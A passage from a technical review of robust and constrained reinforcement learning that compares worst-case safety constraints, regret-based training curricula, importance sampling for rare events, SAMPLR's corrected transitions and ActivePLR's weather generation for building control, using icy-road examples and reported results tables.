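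Their counterexample has two states, A and B. Each step in A earns one point of reward, and each step in B earns one point towards a separate safety score. From A, the policy can stay or try to move to B. The attempt succeeds with a fixed but unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and from B the policy always returns to A. The goal is the highest worst-case reward whose worst-case safety score meets a floor. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a floor of 0.1, their formulas give:

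| Policy | Worst-case reward | Worst-case safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Never try to move | 2 | 0 |
| Try with probability 0.42 at each step in A | 1.727 | 0.1 |
| Always try to move | 1.455 | 0.222 |

The policy in the middle row is the best one that decides afresh at each step and meets the floor, but it doesn't have the highest weighted score at any multiplier. Never trying scores highest when the multiplier is below about 2.45, and always trying scores highest when it is above that. At 2.45, before subtracting the constant for the floor, these two policies both score 2 and the middle policy scores 1.97.

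The failure occurs because the two scores have different worst cases. Reward is lowest when attempts usually succeed and the policy spends more time in B, while the safety score is lowest when attempts usually fail. If the success probability were known, the two scores would add up to 2, and policies that sometimes try would lie on a straight line between the two extremes. When each score is calculated for its own worst case, those policies fall below the line.

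The problem remains if the designer maximises base return instead of worst-case reward. If attempts succeed half the time in the base environment, the best step-by-step policy has a base return of 1.810, while the weighted score implies 1.820. The difference is small here, and Ma and colleagues' proof doesn't show how large it would be in a realistic task.

Choosing a policy at random at the start of each episode closes the gap. A designer who picks "always try" for 45 percent of episodes and "never try" for the rest gets a safety score of 0.1 and a worst-case reward of 1.755. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* proves that strong duality holds when the designer draws a deterministic policy at random in this way. Ma and colleagues regard this as a different problem from the usual one, where a single policy may randomise at every step. The distinction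 matters in practice because the designer must decide whether it is acceptable to run a building under one of two quite different controllers, chosen at random.

Ma and colleagues' own algorithm, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), does without a multiplier. It estimates the worst-case reward and every worst-case safety score, and then does one of three things:

1. If the policy misses a floor by more than a small tolerance, the next update improves that safety score.
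2. If the policy meets the floors but its reward has dropped below the current target, the next update improves the reward.
3. If it meets the floors and the target, the algorithm records the policy and makes its reward the new target.

Recording good policies avoids the problem of the car in round 16, whose most recent policy was unsafe. But the guarantee is limited, because the policy's shortfall from the best one shrinks with training only to an amount proportional to the size of the uncertainty set, and the amount by which it may miss a floor includes a similar term. The guarantee is therefore weakest for designers who want protection against very different conditions.

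In a 4 × 6 grid world, an agent can take a short path past dangerous squares or a longer, safer one. Its expected cost must stay below 0.2, and hitting a dangerous square or the boundary adds 1. Ignoring discounting, this allows nearly one collision every five episodes. RRPO learned the longer path. CRPO, a similar algorithm that does not account for model uncertainty, learned the short one, which can break the limit when the floor is slippery. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to climb a hill without exceeding a speed limit. Both algorithms reached the goal under normal gravity, but when gravity rose from 0.0025 to 0.003, RRPO broke the speed limit much less than CRPO.

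These two experiments show the value of planning for the worst case, but they don't show that avoiding multipliers helps, because neither RRPO nor CRPO uses one. A third experiment, on HalfCheetah with a limit on energy use, is more informative about multipliers because it compares RRPO with a robust method that uses one. RRPO performed better within the energy limit, though avoiding the multiplier may not be the reason.

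### Floors that differ between environments

A single worst-case floor treats all environments alike, even though some are much harder than others. A score of 4 is the best possible on ice and a poor one on a dry road. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, take the floor in each environment from the policy already in use, π_B. They maximise the smallest improvement over it:

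maximise over π the minimum over φ in Φ of (J(π, φ) − J(π_B, φ))

The new policy is never worse than the old one in any environment in the uncertainty set. This suits a company that would not accept any loss of base return, but it rules out any change that improves return in one environment by lowering it in another. If the car currently drives slowly, it can't switch to driving fast, which would gain 4 points on dry roads but lose 94 on ice. If it currently drives fast, it can't slow down either, because that would lose 4 points on dry roads, so the method would keep the dangerous policy.

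The method can improve a policy when the improvement doesn't worsen performance in one environment to raise it in another. Petrik and colleagues give an example with two environments, where the old policy earns 2 in the first and 1 in the second. One alternative earns 3 and 1, and another earns 2 and 2. Neither alone guarantees a gain, because each only matches the old policy in one environment. Choosing between them with a coin toss earns 2.5 and 1.5 on average, a gain of 0.5 in both.

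A more common test would accept a new policy only if its worst return is at least as high as the old policy's best. The old policy would fail this test against itself, because its worst return is 1 and its best is 2. Comparing the two policies in the same environment avoids this, but makes the problem NP-hard. The problem becomes tractable if the transition probabilities under the old policy are known exactly, because the old policy's return is then the same in every environment.

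Robust satisficing sets a target instead and lets the policy fall further below it in environments that are further from the base. In its usual form, the designer chooses a target T and the algorithm finds the policy with the smallest k for which

J(π, φ) ≥ T − k × distance(φ, φ₀) for every φ

At φ₀ the distance is zero, so the base return must be at least the target. Elsewhere the return can fall below the target, and k measures how fast the guaranteed return declines as conditions get worse. With only a dry and an icy road, a target of 9 gives the same policy as a base floor of 9. With more environments, the two can give different policies. A building controller would have to stay near its target on a slightly warm day but could fall further below it in a heatwave, whereas the ordinary worst case depends only on the heatwave.

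Ruan, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Satisficing MDPs*, apply the idea to Markov decision processes because they consider the worst-case objective overly conservative. They report that their model's average and percentile returns were competitive with those of other models. The target is easier to explain to a building owner than a weight or the radius of an uncertainty set, but the designer still has to choose how to measure distance, for example by deciding whether ten degrees of extra heat is as far from normal as a storm.

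### Choosing among equally robust policies

Several policies can share the best worst-case return, so a designer may be able to gain base return without giving up any worst-case return. Abate and colleagues propose choosing a best-effort policy from among them, meaning one that no other policy strictly dominates. One policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment in the uncertainty set and better in at least one. Abate and colleagues also prove that if the uncertainty set is rectangular, at least one policy is both best-effort and optimal in the worst case.

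Their algorithm first finds all the policies with the best worst-case return. If there is more than one, it keeps those with the highest return in the most favourable environment. If there is still a tie, it compares how quickly returns rise as conditions move away from the worst case, and if necessary how they fall as conditions move away from the best.

They tested this on a slippery grid where the agent can move in each direction with either of two actions. One action fails with a fixed probability p. The other fails with an unknown probability that is at most p, so it is never worse and may be better. PRISM, a standard planner, optimises only for the worst case, in which the two actions tie. On a grid of 10,000 squares, PRISM chose the better action in 85 percent of states when that action came first in the program's list, but in only 21 percent when it came last. A second planning pass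 for the most favourable environment raised both figures to 100 percent and increased the running time from about 50 seconds to about 55. On small grids, the second pass roughly doubled the running time.

So an arbitrary detail, such as the order of a list, can determine how well a robust policy performs under normal conditions. Part of the measured loss in normal performance from robustness may come from such details, and that part can be removed without lowering the worst-case return. In the icy road example, none of the loss can be removed this way, because driving slowly is the only policy with a worst-case return of 4 and is therefore already best-effort.

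The tie-break also compares returns in the most favourable environment rather than the base environment. Suppose two policies tie in the worst case. The first earns 5 in the base environment and 9 in the most favourable one, and the second earns 7 and 8. Neither dominates the other, but the algorithm would choose the first and lose 2 points of base return. A designer who cares about the base environment should break ties by base return instead, which is the lexicographic method with the worst case first and a tolerance of zero. If that leaves a single policy, it is also best-effort, because any policy that dominated it would do at least as well in both the worst case and the base environment, and so would also have survived the tie-break.

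Exact ties are probably rare when returns depend on many continuous quantities. Abate and colleagues suggest extending the method to policies that are nearly optimal in the worst case. This would help in more problems, but the designer would again have to decide how much worst-case return to give up.

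## Practising rare conditions often without learning to expect them

Whichever score or limit a designer chooses, the learner has to find out how policies perform on ice, but at the natural rate only 1 percent of its trips are icy. The designer can make ice more common in the simulator, but once more than about 4.1 percent of trips are icy, a car that can't see the ice will learn to drive slowly everywhere, even if real roads are icy far less often. Importance sampling avoids this by giving each icy trip a smaller weight. A newer method, SAMPLR, keeps the icy trips at full weight and corrects the rewards and next states that the learner trains on.

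### Weighting each trip by its true probability

Let p be the true share of icy trips and s the share in the simulator. Importance sampling multiplies the return of each trip by its true probability divided by its sampled probability:

icy trip: p/s

dry trip: (1 − p)/(1 − s)

If p is 1 percent and s is 50 percent, an icy trip gets a weight of 0.02 and a dry trip a weight of 1.98. The weighted return of driving fast then averages 0.5 × 0.02 × (−90) + 0.5 × 1.98 × 10 = 9.0, the same as on real roads. This holds for any s above 0 and below 1, so the extra ice doesn't bias the learner towards caution.

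The choice of s does affect how much the weighted return varies from trip to trip. For the fast policy,

variance = 0.81/s + 98.01/(1 − s) − 81

where 0.81 is (0.01 × 90)², 98.01 is (0.99 × 10)² and 81 is the square of the average return. The table adds the slow policy, and also the difference between the two policies when both drive under the same conditions.

| Icy trips in the simulator | Weight, dry | Weight, icy | Variance, fast | Variance, slow | Variance, fast minus slow |
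|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (natural rate) | 1 | 1 | 99 | 0.04 | 95 |
| 8.3% | 1.08 | 0.12 | 36 | 2.7 | 19 |
| 19% | 1.22 | 0.05 | 44 | 7.8 | 15 |
| 50% | 1.98 | 0.02 | 117 | 35 | 24 |

The estimate of the fast policy's return has the lowest variance when 8.3 percent of trips are icy. The designer then needs only about a third as many trips for the same accuracy as without oversampling. At 50 percent, the estimate is worse than with no oversampling, because there are half as many dry trips and each has almost double the weight. For the slow policy, even 8.3 percent is too much, since its return barely depends on ice. If the goal is only to find out which speed is better, 19 percent is best, and 50 percent is still far better than the natural rate. The best percentage of icy trips therefore depends on what is being estimated and on the policy, which changes throughout training.

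### Learning how often to show the rare condition

*OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) adjusts the sampling rate during training by alternating between two updates. The first is an ordinary policy-gradient update, multiplied by the episode's importance weight. The second changes the sampling distribution to reduce the variance of the first update, summed over all the policy's parameters. Rare episodes can have much larger rewards than ordinary ones, so *OFFER* also gives each parameter its own step size.

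Under some technical conditions, the policy converges to a local optimum of the true average return with any sampling distribution that gives every event a nonzero probability, and a poor distribution only slows convergence.

One test of OFFER used a version of Mountain Car, the hill-climbing task. In 1 percent of episodes, the landscape shifts to the right and every penalty is 1,000 times as large. If episodes are equally long, these rare ones contribute about ten times as much to the average penalty as all the others together. An ordinary policy-gradient learner improved on the normal episodes but made almost no progress on the average across all episodes. OFFER ended up showing the rare event in about 80 percent of training episodes and did far better overall, though it learned the normal episodes more slowly.

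In that test, the policy could see which kind of episode it was in. When it couldn't, OFFER raised the rate of disaster episodes to about 90 percent. The policy again learned more slowly on normal episodes at first but soon caught up, because the two landscapes were similar enough for practice on one to help with the other. Without importance weights, it would have learned to act as if nine in ten episodes were disasters.

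The weights become a problem when the rare condition can occur at many points in an episode. Suppose a road has 50 bends, each icy with probability 1 percent, and the simulator raises this to 8.3 percent. The weight of a trip is then a product of 50 ratios. Trips without any ice make up 61 percent of real trips but only 1.3 percent of simulated ones, so each gets a weight of about 47. By a common rule of thumb, 1,000 weighted trips from this simulator are about as informative as 33 unweighted ones. The designer also has to know the transition probabilities to calculate the weights.

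Q-learning can avoid the long product of ratios because it updates one step at a time, using only that step's ratio. *FIRE* (Siew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses it to decide where a mobile network should run a user's computing service and whether to keep a backup copy on another server. Backups cost money every day and help only when a server fails. The simulator makes failures more common, in proportion to their contribution to total cost, and weights in the updates correct for their true probability. Siew and colleagues prove that the basic version converges to the optimal policy, and in their simulations it reduced costs when servers failed, unlike ordinary Q-learning.

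### Choosing the sampling rate by its results

Paul, Osborne and Whiteson (2018), in *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, do without importance weights. Their method, FPO, accepts that a changed sampling rate biases each update, and looks for the rate that will produce the best next policy. In each round:

1. It picks a sampling distribution and updates the policy on episodes drawn from it.
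2. It runs the new policy in every condition and adds up the returns, each multiplied by the true probability of that condition.
3. It records the result in a statistical model, which predicts how good the next policy will be for any sampling distribution, given the current policy.

A neural network has too many parameters for such a model, so FPO describes the current policy by a "fingerprint", a rough summary of the states the policy visits or the actions it takes. In the icy road example, a sampling rate that made the car too cautious would show up in step 2 as a lower average return at the true ice rate.

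The table gives the median true average return over ten runs. In the first task, an agent walks towards a cliff whose position varies and loses 5,000 points if it falls. In the second, a simulated cheetah has a target speed of 2, but in 2 percent of cases the target is 4 and carries a large bonus. In the third, an ant that moves at a speed above 2 has a 5 percent chance of damage, which ends the episode with a large penalty.

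| Method | Cliff | Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural rates | −136 | 1,071 | −1,669 |
| OFFER | – | 1,097 | – |
| EPOpt | 282 | 4,066 | −1,607 |
| A random sampling rate each round | 359 | 2,133 | 576 |
| Every condition, weighted by true probability | – | 2,796 | 273 |
| FPO | 442 | 5,464 | 674 |

EPOpt, which trains on the worst share of episodes, has a different goal, so its scores are not directly comparable. (For the cheetah, Paul and colleagues trained it on the best episodes instead.) More surprisingly, FPO did about twice as well on both tasks as the learner in the fifth row, which saw every condition and gave each its correct weight. Correct weights ensure that the policy improves in the right direction on average, but not that it learns quickly or avoids a poor local optimum.

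FPO's cheetah often ran at speeds between 2 and 4, which suggests that it gave up some ordinary reward for the rare bonus. That is the right choice for average return, but a designer who prioritises the base environment might not want it.

On the ant task, training with a fixed damage rate between 30 and 70 percent was slower at first but eventually matched FPO. Exaggerating the danger did no lasting harm because moving slowly is already the best policy at the true rate of 5 percent. On the icy road, exaggerating the danger would change the best policy.

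### Choosing training levels by regret

A designer may want to vary the entire layout of a maze or racetrack instead of a few sampling rates. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) uses the word "level" for an environment in which every free parameter has a fixed value. Unsupervised environment design automatically generates levels that adapt to the learner as it improves. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes it as a game in which a student maximises its return and a teacher picks the levels that score highest under some rule. If the rule gives every level the same score, the teacher picks at random, which is domain randomisation.

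A teacher that picks the levels with the lowest return tends to choose impossible ones. If a bridge is out, every policy fails and the student learns nothing. Regret avoids this, because the best policy also fails there and the gap between the two is zero. If the teacher maximises regret and the student minimises it, the student's goal is minimax regret:

minimise over π the maximum over φ in Φ of [(maximum over π′ of J(π′, φ)) − J(π, φ)]

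Computing exact regret requires the best possible return on every level, which is usually unknown. Many methods instead use positive value loss, which roughly measures how much better an episode went than the student's value estimate predicted.

Prioritized level replay finds high-regret levels by random search. Jiang and colleagues use the robust version, which keeps a buffer of levels and repeats these steps:

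1. With some probability, draw a new level at random, run the policy on it without training, and estimate the regret. If the buffer is full, the level goes in only if it scores higher than the level least likely to be replayed, which it replaces.
2. Otherwise, draw a level from the buffer, train on it and update its score.

The probability of replaying a stored level combines its score with the time since its last replay:

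replay probability = (1 − ρ) × (share based on score) + ρ × (share based on age)

The second term stops the buffer from relying on scores from a much earlier policy. If the teacher and student reach an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own choices, the student has a minimax-regret policy.

### How regret teaches a false frequency of danger

In the icy-road example, this policy is far too cautious for the true ice rate. Suppose the car drives fast on a share q of trips and can't tell whether the road is icy. Its regret is 4(1 − q) on a dry road and 94q on an icy one. If it always drives slowly, only dry roads have regret, so the teacher shows dry roads and the car learns to drive fast more often. Regret on icy roads then rises to as much as 94, so the teacher switches to icy roads and the car learns to slow down again.

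The two regrets are equal when q is 4/98, or about 4.1 percent, so the car drives slowly on about 96 percent of trips. At equilibrium, the teacher also shows ice on about 4.1 percent of trips, the rate at which both speeds have the same average return. On real roads, where 1 percent of trips have ice, the car's average return is about 6.1, compared with 9.0 if it always drove fast.

The car has a regret of 3.8 on both kinds of road at this point, and more training can't reduce it unless the car can detect the ice. So the teacher will keep replaying these levels after the student has nothing more to learn from them.

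A simple remedy is to draw the hidden condition at its true frequency and let the teacher control everything else. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. It worked well in their fruit-choice game. But on the road, it removes the extra practice on ice that was the reason for choosing the levels.

### How SAMPLR corrects each step

SAMPLR, short for Sample-Matched PLR, lets the teacher choose icy levels as often as it likes. The car drives on them, and at every step the method asks what would probably happen next on a real road, given what has happened so far. In the driving experiment, where each tile of track can have black ice, one step works like this:

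1. Copy the car's exact position and motion into a second simulator.
2. Calculate the posterior over the hidden condition from the true frequencies and the history so far.
3. Redraw the ice on every tile the car has not yet visited, using the posterior.
4. Let the policy choose an action and carry it out in the second simulator. The result is a "fictitious transition", with its own reward r′ and next state s″.
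5. Train on that transition.

For the update, the learner needs the difference between what it predicted and what happened. In its usual form, with s′ as the state in the second simulator and V as the learner's value estimate, this is

error = r′ + γV(s″) − V(s′)

The teacher's regret estimates use the same corrected errors.

In the driving experiment, the posterior is easy to calculate. Each track has its own ice rate, drawn from a Beta(1, 15) distribution with an average of 6.25 percent. After a car has crossed N₊ icy tiles and N₋ dry ones, the posterior is Beta(1 + N₊, 15 + N₋), and the expected ice rate on the rest of the track is

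(1 + N₊)/(16 + N₊ + N₋)

After 24 dry tiles, the expected rate is 2.5 percent. If four of the 24 were icy, it is 12.5 percent.

In the example of the car in its garage, half of the training trips have ice. Under ordinary training, driving fast has an average return of −40. SAMPLR redraws the ice at its true rate of 1 percent before calculating the reward, so driving fast averages 9.0 and driving slowly averages 5.98, and the car learns to drive fast. If the car later skids and its history makes ice certain, the posterior probability of ice is 1, so the car trains on real icy conditions. It does so far more often than it would if ice occurred at its natural rate in training.

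Importance sampling would also have taught the car to drive fast, but it would have cut the weight of each icy trip to 0.02. SAMPLR gives full weight in training to the skids that the teacher made common, and corrects only the prediction of what comes next.

### What the guarantee covers

SAMPLR maximises

average over training histories τ of V(π | τ)

where V(π | τ) is the expected return from that point on, under the true posterior. Changing the training mix changes how often each history appears in the average. It doesn't change which action is best after a given history. If the policy can choose its action separately for every history, a policy that maximises the average is therefore also optimal at the true frequencies, for every history that occurs in training.

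The more ambitious theorem concerns policies that are only nearly optimal. Ordinary training can stop within ε of the best average return while doing terribly in a rare condition, like the car that can see ice but drives fast anyway. Jiang and colleagues prove that SAMPLR's policy is within ε on every level, however rare:

U_φ(π) ≥ U_φ(π′) − ε for every level φ and every other policy π′

Here U_φ averages V(π | τ) over the histories that arise on level φ. The result holds because the teacher trains the policy on the levels where the policy's shortfall is largest. If the shortfall is at most ε on those levels, it is at most ε on every level.

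This promise is weaker than it may sound, because the comparison is with policies that also can't see the ice and also expect it at the true rate. A car trained with SAMPLR leaves the garage fast and scores −90 if the road turns out to be icy, so its worst-case return is as bad as an ordinary policy's. SAMPLR removes excess caution and improves the car's reactions once it has evidence of danger, but it does not make the car prepare for dangers so unlikely that ignoring them gives a better average return.

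A designer who wants more caution than that can deliberately enter a higher ice rate. At 5 percent, the car would drive slowly, whatever share of its practice was on ice. The designer can therefore set how often the car practises on ice separately from how likely it should expect ice to be, which may be the method's most useful feature for trading off base return against robustness.

### Fruit choice and black ice

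In the fruit-choice game, the hidden condition affects only the final reward, so SAMPLR and naive grounding are the same method. Agents trained with this method learned to choose the banana whenever they reached the last room, while agents trained with domain randomisation or uncorrected level replay did not learn to do so consistently in 200 million steps. The correction mattered less when the apple's share was 50 or 30 percent, because the banana is then clearly the better choice and the teacher has to distort the frequencies further before the agent switches to the apple.

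The driving test is a harder case because ice affects the car long before the episode ends. On an icy tile, friction is zero and the car can neither accelerate nor brake. The images given to the policy don't show the ice. The researchers trained each method for five million steps, then tested it on Formula 1 tracks, which are longer and more complex than the training tracks. The table gives mean returns and standard errors over ten runs.

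| Share of icy tiles | Domain randomisation | Level replay | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural rates | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 20% | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
| 40% | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 60% | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
| 80% | −131 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

At natural ice rates, SAMPLR and naive grounding scored about the same, so the extra practice on ice did not measurably reduce performance. At 40 percent ice, a rate that only about one track in 2,100 reaches under the Beta(1, 15) distribution, SAMPLR scored 195 and naive grounding 75. SAMPLR's advantage was statistically significant at 40, 60 and 80 percent, though no method made much progress along the track at 60 or 80 percent.

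Uncorrected level replay did worst in every row because it showed the car less ice than domain randomisation did. Returns are larger on dry tracks, so estimated regret tends to be larger there too, and the teacher selected those tracks more often. A regret-based teacher can therefore make dangerous conditions look too rare, as well as too common as in the icy-road example.

The top row is an average over naturally icy tracks, so it is not quite the base return on a dry track. The experiment also departs from the theorem, which assumes a policy that can use its whole history. The driving network has no memory and receives one image at a time, so it can't count the icy tiles it has crossed, although the training method does. SAMPLR's gains probably come mostly from more practice at handling skids.

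### A simulator that can restart anywhere, and known frequencies

SAMPLR needs a simulator that it can set to any state at every step. Most simulators allow this or can be modified to, but a physical car can't be set to an arbitrary state. Where no such simulator exists, Jiang and colleagues suggest learning a model of the environment. In their experiment they used a perfect copy of the environment, so that errors in a learned model would not obscure the result. Running this second simulator also makes training slower: a run took 42 hours, compared with about 24 for the other methods.

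The true frequencies may be harder to obtain. A building manager can look them up in weather records, but nobody has good records of events that have hardly ever happened. If the designer enters an ice rate of 1 percent and the true rate is 5 percent, the car will drive fast and average 5.0, although driving slowly would average 5.9. More training won't reveal the mistake, because SAMPLR corrects every step towards the wrong rate. Importance sampling has the same weakness, since its weights use the same frequencies.

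### Later studies of adaptive curricula

The theorem also assumes that the teacher finds the levels with the most regret. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested two common estimates of regret, including the one SAMPLR uses, in a simulated robot-navigation task. The estimates were poor at finding levels the robot could solve only sometimes, and they often prioritised levels it had already mastered. Training worked well when the researchers used something close to true regret and left out impossible levels, so the problem seems to lie in the estimates rather than in the idea of prioritising high-regret levels.

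Rutherford and colleagues' own method scores a level by p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that succeed. This "learnability" is highest when half the attempts succeed and zero for levels that the robot always or never solves. The method tries 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores in a buffer and mixes them with new random ones. In single-robot navigation, every method had a similar average success rate, but this one did better on the worst levels. It was designed for deterministic tasks that end in success or failure, and it doesn't correct for hidden conditions. If a car always crashed on icy levels, those levels would have zero learnability and drop out of the buffer, even though a safety engineer would want the car to practise on them.

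A teacher can also choose good levels for a student that can no longer learn from them. *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on a large family of two-dimensional physics tasks. On the most complex tasks, level replay kept giving high priority to levels that the agent rarely solved. The agent's value estimates also became worse at ranking outcomes, and its network weights grew steadily. Limiting the size of the weights and changing how the network predicts value improved results without any change to the teacher. The same two changes also helped with domain randomisation, so adaptive teaching isn't the only cause of the problem. When a curriculum seems to leave a policy weak in rare conditions, making the learner more stable may therefore help without changing the curriculum.

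*Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compares fourteen ways of choosing terrain for five simulated four-legged robots. It also tests each policy on flat ground, to check that practice on rough terrain had not made ordinary walking worse. The table shows success rates for four of the methods on three of the robots. The held-out terrain includes stairs, trenches and waves in patterns that none of the policies trained on.

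| Training terrain | Go1, flat | Go1, held-out | Barkour, flat | Barkour, held-out | W01-TEK, flat | W01-TEK, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, full difficulty range | 65.7% | 30.2% | 90.9% | 22.3% | 87.3% | 52.5% |
| Random, easy only | 69.3% | 38.6% | 92.9% | 28.3% | 93.7% | 55.4% |
| Level replay | 67.1% | 38.3% | 92.2% | 37.0% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| Harder after each success | 68.6% | 45.8% | 92.6% | 42.8% | 89.6% | 58.9% |

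Simply making difficult terrain common did worst in every column. Training on easy terrain alone did better, even on the held-out set. Raising the difficulty as the robot succeeded did best on that set. Compared with training on easy terrain, it lost less than a point on flat ground for Go1 and Barkour, and about 4 points for W01-TEK. Much of the W01-TEK loss was avoidable, because ACCEL, a method that makes small edits to stored levels, scored 93.8 percent on flat ground and 57.5 percent on held-out terrain.

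The flat-ground test is not very sensitive. Some commands include turns that stop even a perfect walker from covering the required distance, which limits success to about 70 percent for Go1 and 95 percent for Barkour. Several methods were close to those limits. A robot succeeds if it covers the distance without falling, so a policy that walked more slowly could still pass. None of the fourteen methods trained on flat ground alone, so the results don't measure how much training for robustness reduces performance on flat ground.

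Gilewicz and colleagues found no method that was best for every robot and kind of terrain. On three of the five robots, the best method on random terrain was not the best on held-out terrain. Their controllers can't see the ground and react to it through the legs, so the terrain ahead is a hidden condition. None of the fourteen methods corrects for how often it shows each kind of terrain.

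## Generating training environments around the base environment

Weather drawn at random from the building simulator's full range will rarely resemble an ordinary year in Arizona. Jang and colleagues designed their training method, ActivePLR, for buildings where performance in ordinary years matters most. It searches for weather in which the controller's predictions are unreliable, but penalises weather far from the base environment φ₀.

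### One cycle of ActivePLR

The search relies on the critic's predictions of future return. To estimate how uncertain a prediction is, Jang and colleagues use Monte Carlo dropout. They run the critic ten times on the same input, each time switching off about a tenth of its neurons at random, and calculate the variance of the ten predictions V:

u = average of V² − (average of V)²

If five runs predict a return of −30 and the other five predict −50, the variance is 100. If all ten predict about −40, it is close to zero. A high variance suggests that the critic was trained on few inputs of this kind. Variance does not measure danger or regret. If all ten runs predict a similarly low return for a heatwave, the variance is low and the search skips that heatwave, even if a better policy exists for it.

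The weather readings are part of the controller's input. The program can therefore calculate how u would change if the air were slightly hotter or more humid, without running the simulator. One training cycle has five steps:

1. Choose at random between replaying stored weather and generating new weather. Replay becomes more likely as the store fills up.
2. To generate new weather, adjust φ in 91 small steps, each in the direction that most increases u(φ) − γ × distance(φ, φ₀).
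3. During the search, use Lagrange multipliers to keep every weather variable within its limits.
4. Simulate a year with the resulting weather, and train the policy and the critic on it.
5. Store the weather with a score based on the critic's prediction error, which determines how often prioritised level replay will bring it back.

A simpler version, ActiveRL, has no store and generates new weather every time. Both versions set the weather once per simulated year. SAMPLR would have had to reset the simulator every simulated hour, which Jang and colleagues estimate would have taken 104 days.

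The search in step 2 uses only the first state of the episode, so it finds weather for which the critic's estimates are uncertain at that hour and date. This may not be the weather that causes the most trouble in July.

### What the distance penalty controls

The coefficient γ is the penalty per unit of distance from φ₀, so the search moves farther away only while each further unit adds more than γ to the uncertainty. In an invented example, the uncertainty at distance d is 4d/(1 + d) and the weather limits lie at a distance of 6. The uncertainty then rises at a rate of 4/(1 + d)², so the search stops where this rate equals γ or at the limit, whichever comes first.

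| γ | Distance of the generated weather from φ₀ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 (the limit) |
| 0.04 | 6 (the limit) |
| 0.25 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 or more | 0 |

With a small γ, the controller trains on weather that may never occur, while a large γ keeps the search at φ₀, so ActiveRL becomes ordinary training in the base environment.

The pseudocode for ActiveRL squares the distance, which makes the penalty very weak close to φ₀. With this squared penalty, the search in this example would move to a distance of about 0.3 from φ₀ even at γ = 4. Units also matter, because the distance combines all five weather variables. Unless the designer rescales these variables, a 10-degree change in wind direction counts as much as a 10 °C rise in air temperature.

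The penalty only influences which environments the method generates. It doesn't guarantee any level of base return, because base return isn't part of the search objective. If practice in humid weather made the controller 20 percent worse in ordinary Arizona weather, γ would stay the same, whereas a Lagrange multiplier enforcing a minimum base return would rise. A designer who uses ActivePLR has to test the finished controller in the base environment to find out how much performance it lost there.

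### Results in the simulated building

Jang and colleagues trained each method five times and tested it in the Arizona weather and five extreme conditions. They compared ActivePLR with domain randomisation, robust level replay, ordinary training on the Arizona weather alone, and a rule-based controller. The controller keeps the building warmer in summer than in winter and switches the system off when nobody is inside.

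Rewards in this task are never positive, so a percentage improvement is a reduction in the total penalty for energy use and discomfort. The first column of results sets the rule-based controller's penalty in the base environment at 100 and applies the reported improvements one after another. The second column shows the average drop in reward over the six tests when the simulator ran in 15-minute steps instead of hourly ones.

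| Controller | Penalty in the base environment | Loss in the finer simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 100 | little or none |
| Domain randomisation | 91 | about 7% |
| Robust level replay | 91 | about 7% |
| Ordinary training | 84 | 8.5% |
| ActivePLR | 76 | 3.1% |

Ordinary training beat domain randomisation and robust level replay by 8 percent in the base environment, so indiscriminate variety lowered base performance. ActivePLR beat ordinary training by 9 percent in that environment and by 3 percent over all six tests.

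These two figures imply that the method helped less in extreme weather than in ordinary weather. If the ordinary policy's penalty was about the same in every test, a gain of 9 percent in ordinary weather and 3 percent overall means an average gain of only 1.8 percent in the five extremes. If the penalties were much larger in the extremes, that average would be closer to 3 percent. ActivePLR did significantly better than the other controllers in the hot drought, the storm and the cold snap. It was competitive with them in the humid heatwave and the erratic weather, although Jang and colleagues used the danger of humid heat to introduce the problem. They plot the results of individual tests as learning curves and don't list final scores.

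Comfort improved more clearly. Over the six tests, ActivePLR and ActiveRL had 15 percent fewer days that violated the industry's thermal-comfort standard than ordinary training, the best of the other methods on this measure.

Jang and colleagues used the finer simulation as a stand-in for a real building. ActivePLR lost the least reward of the learned controllers, and ActiveRL lost 6.1 percent. The test covers errors caused by coarse time steps, but the walls, equipment and occupants were the same as in training, and a real building would differ in all of these.

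A further test ran the controllers on 120 weather records from across the United States. ActiveRL earned more reward than every baseline on all 120, with a median gain of 5 percent over ordinary training. This is good evidence that it can handle other climates, but weaker evidence about rare events, because each record is a "typical" year that follows the long-term averages for its location.

### Why wider training might help in ordinary weather

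Requiring a policy to be robust can't raise the best performance achievable in the base environment. So if a controller trained on varied weather outperforms one trained only on Arizona weather when both are tested in Arizona weather, the Arizona-only training must have missed the best policy for Arizona.

One plausible reason is that a year in Arizona has only a few humid afternoons, so a controller trained on that year has little training data for them. The best settings for a humid afternoon are probably much the same in a dry year and a humid one. Because the controller observes the humidity, training on extra humid weather can improve its handling of those afternoons without making it more cautious in dry air. Another possibility is that the varied weather helped the learner escape a mediocre policy reached by ordinary training.

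Moderate variety has also helped in robotics. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), researchers trained a walking robot with narrow, intermediate and wide ranges of physical parameters. The error in forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with the narrow ranges, 0.20 with the intermediate and 0.27 with the wide. They attribute the harm from very wide ranges to conservative behaviour.

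Jang and colleagues conclude that it is worth seeking out realistic weather that makes the agent uncertain. But their experiment can't separate the benefit of uncertainty from the benefit of staying near φ₀, because domain randomisation sampled from the full range of possible weather and ordinary training kept φ fixed. They did not test training on random weather from a narrow range around Arizona's. If that had done as well as ActivePLR, the uncertainty estimates would be unnecessary.

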